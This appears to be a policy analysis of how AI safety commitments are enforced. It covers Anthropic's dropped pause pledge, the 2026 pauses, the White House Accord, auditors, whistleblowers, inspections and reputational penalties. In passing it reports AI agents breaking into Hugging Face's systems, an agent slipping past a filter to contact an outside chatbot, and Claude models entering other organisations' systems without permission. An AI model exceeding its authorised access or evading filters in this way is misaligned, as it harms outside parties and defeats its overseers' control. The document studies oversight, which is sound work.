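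According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the pledge, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version greatly widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened.

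On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the pledge. Anthropic still promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but it turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic (2026) says are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic gave three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a pause would have been hard to justify to others; the US government was not moving towards regulation; and no single company could implement some of the higher safeguards. On the last point, Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases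 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's assessments will be more honest now that no pause depends on them. Under the earlier policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

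Karnofsky is right that when the company that would face the penalty also decides whether it applies, a heavier penalty gives the company more reason to misjudge the evidence. Anthropic fixed this by removing the penalty, but it could instead have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 provides for outside reviewers, but as Williams and Freund point out, it requires them only for very capable models and only when Anthropic has heavily redacted a report.

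In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy always allowed revisions and had an escape clause. One critic replied, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a policy conditional on rivals' actions could have stated this directly, and that the old one read as unconditional. Karnofsky largely concedes this. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

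Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but later became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a famous promise, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Their judgement of the policy seems right, but the episode is discouraging for safety frameworks in general. The developer most associated with the pledge withdrew it before ever having to pause under it, partly because the prospect of having to do so was getting closer.

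Other companies have similar exits. OpenAI's applies if a rival releases a poorly protected high-risk system. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that before using this exit, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's trigger is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a release is public. Anthropic's old clause depended on a prediction about a competitor's unreleased work, and Google's wording hardly specifies a trigger.

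Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will add more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies could lead to the same result. But developers know little about each other's unreleased models, and when Anthropic is uncertain, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards rather than the stronger ones.

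### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

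OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training slipped past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses while calling for tighter AI rules, according to Grande (2026).

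The timing suggests that the incidents mattered more than the promises. OpenAI's summer pause came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and its September pause followed another escape. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic also paused, even though its policy no longer contained a pledge to do so, so the pledge can't have been necessary.

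OpenAI's framework probably contributed to one decision to pause work. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. In the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards during development starting at that level, so managers had a reason to pause. But this happened four weeks after the break-in began, when OpenAI was already under scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have applied the threshold so cautiously without that scrutiny.

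In Fearon's terms, the pauses were sunk costs. They are stronger evidence than a pledge alone that managers at both companies will accept some delay when alarmed. But neither company staked anything that it would lose by resuming too early next time.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main complaint about its old pledge was that a company that stops alone falls behind. A conditional commitment, a promise to act if others do the same, is meant to solve this problem. In *Against racing to AGI*, each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Suppose one side binds itself to hold back if and only if the other does. The other side can no longer race alone, so its best option is to hold back and get 3. The first side gives up its own chance of 4, but it gets 3 instead of the 2 that a race would have brought.

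The promise works only if the side that made it can see what the other side is doing before acting, and cannot race once the other has held back. Otherwise, it could still get the payoff of 4 by racing, so the promise isn't credible.

Economists call a similar arrangement among more than two parties an assurance contract. Each party pledges to contribute, but no pledge takes effect until the number of pledges reaches a threshold. Crowdfunding campaigns often work this way. An AI version would have to include every developer close enough to the frontier to overtake those that slow down. If five companies sign and a sixth that could catch up within months does not, either the threshold is never met or the five give up their lead.

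Karnofsky thinks this is the real situation. He rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of today's competition because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right about them, a conditional promise can't get them to pause, and the others would need a law or some other sanction. He may be too pessimistic about what such companies would do if the promise were binding, because they would then have to race better-funded rivals instead of gaining on them during a pause. But no developer has yet made such a promise.

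Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September 2026. Under its three-step plan, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate globally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match that commitment.

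It makes sense for companies to accept evaluators before agreeing to slow down. An evaluator inside a company is much less of a burden than a slower release schedule, so a developer can accept one even if its competitors don't. A conditional promise to slow down also requires each company to know whether the others are keeping it, and evaluators could provide that information. Altman's reply shows that developers will match a step that burdens them little, but it gives little indication of whether they would match a more demanding one.

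Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because competitors that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm thinks even regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

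### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It took up the idea of outside evaluators but set no limit on the pace of development. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of controls:

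- **Internal controls** that monitor models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats, and that keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

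If companies did all this well, they would address much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July, when the people who saw the warning signs and the people who made decisions did not share the same understanding. The first layer covers the kind of break-in that Hugging Face suffered. However, the company designs the controls, appoints the team, hires the auditor and chooses the committee. None of the four layers requires the auditor to report to the government or the public, and it is unclear how independent an auditor can be of the client that pays it.

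The Accord has no penalties. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either. The president's signature means that companies are making their pledge to him as well as to the public, but Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, so a company that falls short has little reason to expect him to punish it.

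On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. That wording is weaker than the wording for the other steps, although this is the only step in which anyone reviews whether the company has kept its promise.

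The dates are an improvement on 2023. Wang and colleagues recommended that voluntary commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them and allow the public to check them. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. In the formula from the previous section, p is close to 1 for a missed date, although S is only some embarrassment. p is much lower for the controls themselves, because a company can hire an auditor on time and still have poor controls that nobody outside the company hears about.

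On the other two recommendations, the Accord does worse. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, has promised the same four layers as OpenAI. The companies must monitor "critical areas", but *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the officials and companies have not fully defined them. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standards to audit against. The companies are also left to write the standards for their own audits. The signatories acknowledged that they need such standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

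The text says that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Crowell & Moring note that Congress is already considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same principles. Without waiting for Congress, the companies could also make the Accord harder to escape. A company could, for example, sign a contract that requires the auditor to publish its findings, or deposit money that it would lose if the auditor found a serious fault and managers didn't correct it. Either step would be a fairly small burden for an honest signatory, so rivals would have some reason to doubt the commitment of a company that refused.

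## How breaches are detected: auditors, whistleblowers and inspections

A violation has to be detected before it can be punished, so the chance of detection limits p, the chance of punishment in the condition pS ≥ G. The violator usually holds most of the evidence, so an enforcer has to persuade or compel the violator to hand it over, find an insider who will, or look for traces that are hard to hide.

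### Auditors whom the company pays

An auditor sees the documents, systems and staff that the client makes available. The client normally also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports problems may lose the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

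The trial took place in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants must have an outside firm measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

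The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

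Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. In a summary of the trial, Duflo and colleagues add that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Even if all of those reports were correct, auditors identified only about 12% of the plants that were over the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

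Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group and shrinks to 0.11–0.14 if their readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits raised p for everyone, but a plant slightly over the limit faced such a small S that it had little reason to change.

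Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It is the only one of the three state frontier AI laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result and that the auditor and developer can have no other financial ties. The developer must also give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

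These rules prevent the crudest abuses. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing next year's contract, as happened in Gujarat. The companies that signed the White House Accord also hire their own auditors. The Illinois audit is also narrow. In the passage that DLA Piper (2026) quotes, it covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework even if that framework was weak. The public will see only a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

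A state could copy Gujarat by charging every developer a fee, assigning auditors at random and paying a second team to repeat some of the work. The second team could easily rerun a test of a model's hacking ability or check the logs to see whether monitoring was on. Checking a judgement that safeguards are adequate would be much harder, because the field has no agreed measure of adequacy comparable to milligrams of pollutant per litre. Random assignment would also achieve less with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, some of whom may hope to work for a developer later.

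Another option is to hold auditors responsible for what they miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who didn't. Yet the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 accounting standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The standard may not explain the whole increase, because the Enron and WorldCom scandals had just frightened the profession.

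### Employees who report their employer

Employees can see things that a company would not show an auditor. Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the US stock market, 7%. Employees often learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, while an outsider has to go looking for it.

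These are shares of the frauds that came to light. They don't reveal p, because nobody knows how many frauds stayed secret.

Whistleblowers often suffer serious career damage. Among the cases in which the employee's name became public, 82% involved claims that the employee had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. In a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues also report that rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

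By contrast, they found no evidence that the protection against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made employees more likely to come forward. Their data end in 2004, so the law may just have needed more time. But the right to sue after losing your career is a weaker incentive than a share of the money recovered.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report and makes it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person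 who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

SB 53 gives these employees a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for the state. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the rest of the law has no such right. An employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can halt the retaliation while the case continues, must weigh the effect on other potential whistleblowers, and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

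These protections are strong, but they cover only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job is to speed up training runs, and who notices that someone has switched off a safeguard, may not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, although the media exposed 24% of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study, weighted by the size of the fines and settlements.

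### Incidents that companies must report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report their own critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts if the model evaded its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the deception rule.

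The deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, which favours companies that monitor badly. OpenAI's agents began their attack on 10 July, and the company linked them to it on 20 July. If the duty applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, and a company that took another month to notice would have had another month. In Illinois, the limit is 72 hours after the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). This makes it harder to delay reporting by avoiding a conclusion, but it doesn't help if nobody is monitoring for incidents.

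Reporting duties work best when some other channel is likely to expose companies that ignore them, because a company can weigh the cost of reporting an incident against the expected cost of hiding it. Suppose a report would cost the company $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and there is a 20% chance that the incident will come out anyway, bringing the same losses plus a fine. Under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation, hiding the incident has an expected cost of about $10 million, so the company stays silent. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper. If whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 80%, a fine just above $12.5 million would be enough.

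California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. Companies may report more openly as a result. But customers and investors can't punish a company for something they never hear about, and a rival government can't use these reports to check whether American companies are keeping an agreement.

### What one state can check about another

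Governments that want to check on each other have fewer legal powers and more capable opponents. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that a state is using its declared computers as it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which includes training frontier models but not small-scale work.

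| What inspectors examine | What they could learn | How a state could cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many there are and where | Smuggle them or make them secretly | Inspectors could count them now; chips that report their own location need better protection |
| Data centres | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Spread the work over small or hidden sites | Visits are possible now |
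| Energy use | Roughly how much computing takes place | Disguise banned work as permitted work | Needs research |
| Records of computation | Which models a site trained or ran | Falsify or omit records | Needs research |
| Personnel | Whether anyone knows of hidden work | Use loyal staff and threaten the rest | Mostly ready, but nobody knows how well it works |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could monitor their factories. Data centres are harder to find because developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several sites.

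Sampling can help detect large-scale cheating in a chip supply chain. If chips carry a device that reports on their use, inspectors can take apart one in every thousand to look for tampering. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same arithmetic, the chance falls to 1% for a batch of ten. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect preparations for secretly training a large model, which would require many compromised chips, than for smuggling a finished model out of a protected data centre, which might require only one.

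Inspectors could audit records of computation much as accountants audit financial records. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and its operator logs everything they do. Inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether they get the same results. If they can confirm 95% of the total, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, and the inspectors then assess whether that is enough for a training run that the agreement forbids. Rerunning the work would require a computer that both governments trust with the secrets in the logs, and no such computer exists yet.

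Power meters could help establish the total but are much less useful for showing what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find it difficult to distinguish kinds of work by power use alone if a government was trying to fool them. They prefer limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. A group with a slow enough connection can still answer users' questions, but it can't efficiently join others in a large training run.

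In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that states could evade monitoring based on chips and sensors until there is substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but a government can imprison someone who talks to foreign inspectors, which is a more serious threat than any SB 53 covers. A government that opens its data centres to inspectors may also expose military or commercial secrets. It might refuse a visit for that reason alone, so a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

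### Inspectors in past treaties

Older treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body 47% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did.

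International bodies also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. All ten clauses that forbade a state to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance were in bilateral treaties, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a multilateral AI treaty to include such a clause. They recommend continuous monitoring of chips and power, with visits to follow up anything suspicious.

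That recommendation is sensible, but the data show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not what caught violators. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with weapons also has limits. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Arms inspectors earn perhaps $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the people best able to inspect a frontier developer could earn several times that working for one.

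### The Soviet bioweapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States raised suspicions in 1980 but had no right to visit the site, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The West learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik,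 who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

Inspections would have made the Soviet biological weapons programme harder to hide, but they might not have exposed it. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts lied about the work and concealed equipment. The case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet it stayed secret enough to survive for years. An AI project that breaks a treaty could need far fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

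### False alarms and agreed responses

More sensitive monitoring catches more violators, but it also flags more innocent parties. Suppose one of 100 data centres under an agreement is breaking it, and a monitoring system catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant data centres. It will produce five or six false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has about a 15% chance of being correct. A government that retaliated at every alarm would mostly punish states that had complied, but if it ignored the alarms, the monitoring would deter nobody.

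A second check can reduce the problem. If inspectors follow each alarm with another test that has the same error rates but errs independently of the first, a site that fails both has a 77% chance of being guilty. The chance of catching the real violator falls only from 90% to 81%. This is a good reason to use several independent verification methods, as Baker and colleagues propose. A second sensor adds little if the same trick can fool both.

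Someone also has to act when a breach is detected. If inspectors detect 90% of breaches and governments respond to a fifth of those, the probability p that a breach draws a response is only 0.18. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Inspectors would then visit many innocent sites, which is tolerable if visits are quick, protect secrets and aren't treated as punishment.

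Negotiators can agree in advance which findings lead to questions, which to a visit and which to a sanction. Otherwise, each government has to decide how to respond after the breach, when it may need the violator's trade or fear its retaliation, and a violator can expect some governments to do nothing. In Gujarat, plants had good reason to take a very bad reading seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or power to almost a tenth of them, at least temporarily, in the year before the trial.

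## Reputational costs: when lost trust hurts and when it does not

When a breach becomes public, the violator may lose money even if no court or regulator acts. Customers, investors and partners expect more trouble from it, so they may buy less, demand stricter contracts or charge more for credit. A reputational penalty is the loss a violator suffers because others trust it less, beyond any fine or damages. It counts towards S in the condition pS ≥ G.

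The harm from lost trust depends on how much people learn from the breach and on what alternatives they have. A breach that everyone expected changes few minds, and a customer with no good alternative may keep buying from a company it no longer trusts.

### Separating lost trust from fines

Economists usually estimate reputational penalties with an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price they would have expected without that news. They estimate the expected price from how closely the shares followed the stock market beforehand, typically over about a year.

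Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in line with the market. On the day a regulator fines it $60 million, the market rises by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4%. The news has cost shareholders about 5%, or $500 million. The fine accounts for $60 million of this, and the other $440 million is the estimated loss of reputation.

This estimate is what remains after subtracting the known costs, so it can include costs other than lost trust, such as the time managers will spend dealing with investigators.

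### Cheated customers and harmed outsiders

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged less than $24 million per company. The 384 companies with enough data together lost $152.5 billion in share value. About a quarter of that loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9% came from fines and settlements with shareholders. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, about 7.5 times the legal penalties. The reputational loss tended to be greater at companies that relied more on informal understandings with their business partners.

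These cases lasted more than four years on average, so the researchers had to add up share-price reactions to several announcements. British cases from the following decade give a cleaner measure, because UK financial regulators then normally announced a case only after they had finished it and set the penalty, and shareholders almost never sued afterwards. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) started with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011 and kept the 40 that involved listed companies, had not leaked, and did not coincide with other news that could confuse the result.

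Those companies lost an average of 1.68% of their value over three days. Fines accounted for 0.15% and compensation for 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%. That is about five times the fines and compensation together; the paper's figure of nearly nine times compares it with the fines alone. The reputational loss did not rise with the size of the payment, so a public finding of misconduct may hurt a company even if the fine is small.

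However, this was true only when the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling mortgage policies. In those 26 cases, the reputational loss averaged 2.31%. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering, and Armour and colleagues found no significant loss.

Pollution also mostly harms people who don't trade with the company responsible. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, concluded that legal penalties discipline polluters more than lost reputation does. The figures here come from a summary of the study by Mirova, an investment firm. The sample covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported. But in the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26%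 of the company's value, more than the 0.62% that shareholders lost. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss remained for reputation to explain, but this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Misconduct | Cases | Who was harmed | Reputational loss compared with legal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, 1978–2002 | 384 | Investors | About 7.5 times as large |
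| UK financial misconduct, 2001–2011 | 26 | Customers or investors | About 7.5 times as large |
| UK financial misconduct, 2001–2011 | 14 | Outsiders | None detectable |
| Environmental violations, 1980–2000 | 148 | Mostly outsiders | None detectable |

This is probably because people who deal with a company mainly want to know how it will treat them. False accounts give an investor reason to doubt the next set, but customers learn little about the quality of a company's chemicals from a spill.

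The evidence on pollution is fairly strong. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and again found no significant reputational penalty in newer data. The British evidence on outsiders is weaker because half of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly, which few people would find shocking. None of these studies can show how investors would react to a company that had caused a catastrophe.

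### AI risks that fall on outsiders

If AI companies resemble polluters, a developer that endangers the public has little to fear from its customers. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most victims would probably not be paying customers of the developer. The immediate victim of the July break-in was Hugging Face, and ChatGPT's customers could keep using the product as before.

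When a breach harms outsiders rather than customers or investors, the law has to supply more of the penalty. Wehrly makes this point about pollution in a research summary for Seattle University, and Armour and colleagues argue on VoxEU that regulators should punish harm to outsiders much more heavily than harm to customers or investors. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion from a breach and has a 50% chance of being caught and punished. To be deterred, it must expect to lose $2 billion if it is punished. A $300 million fine is enough if customers would also take away business worth $1.7 billion, but the fine has to be the full $2 billion if they wouldn't react. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, where the victims would mostly be outsiders, yet its maximum fine per violation is a tiny fraction of $2 billion.

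The comparison with pollution is imperfect because an AI accident can reveal something about the product. A bank deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its computer systems has good reason to care about the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents broke into another company's systems, because it is evidence about the bank's own risk.

An incident that damages trust in a developer can also attract customers. If its agents break into a well-known platform, a company looking for a model to test its own defences might be impressed by their capability. Other breaches of a safety agreement would give customers almost no reason to leave. If a developer skipped its tests for biological risks, its product would work just as well for ordinary users and might reach them sooner. Reputation is therefore likely to deter developers from releasing unreliable agents more than from neglecting safeguards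 against rare disasters.

### Safety rankings

Customers can't react to differences in safety that they don't know about. Published rankings, in which outside experts compare developers, are meant to inform them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first of nine companies with 2.66 points, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

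The rankings change. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible. By the following summer, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta may have improved because it wanted a better grade or for other reasons, and a change in rank also depends on what the other companies did.

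A ranking also puts little pressure on companies that all weaken their commitments together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Those companies took the top four places in the index, so a customer who wanted to punish them by switching to another company in it would have had to choose one with a lower overall grade.

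The grades also don't measure how likely a company is to have an accident. They combine technical tests with governance and transparency, so publishing more can help raise a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. On 10 July, three days after Axios covered the index, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI may still have had the best testing programme of the nine companies, but a buyer could not have inferred from its rank that the tests were secure.

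Some customers may also want practices that the reviewers mark down. The reviewers flagged the industry's move into military AI as an emerging risk, but that move makes a developer more useful to a defence ministry.

### Revenue after the incidents of 2026

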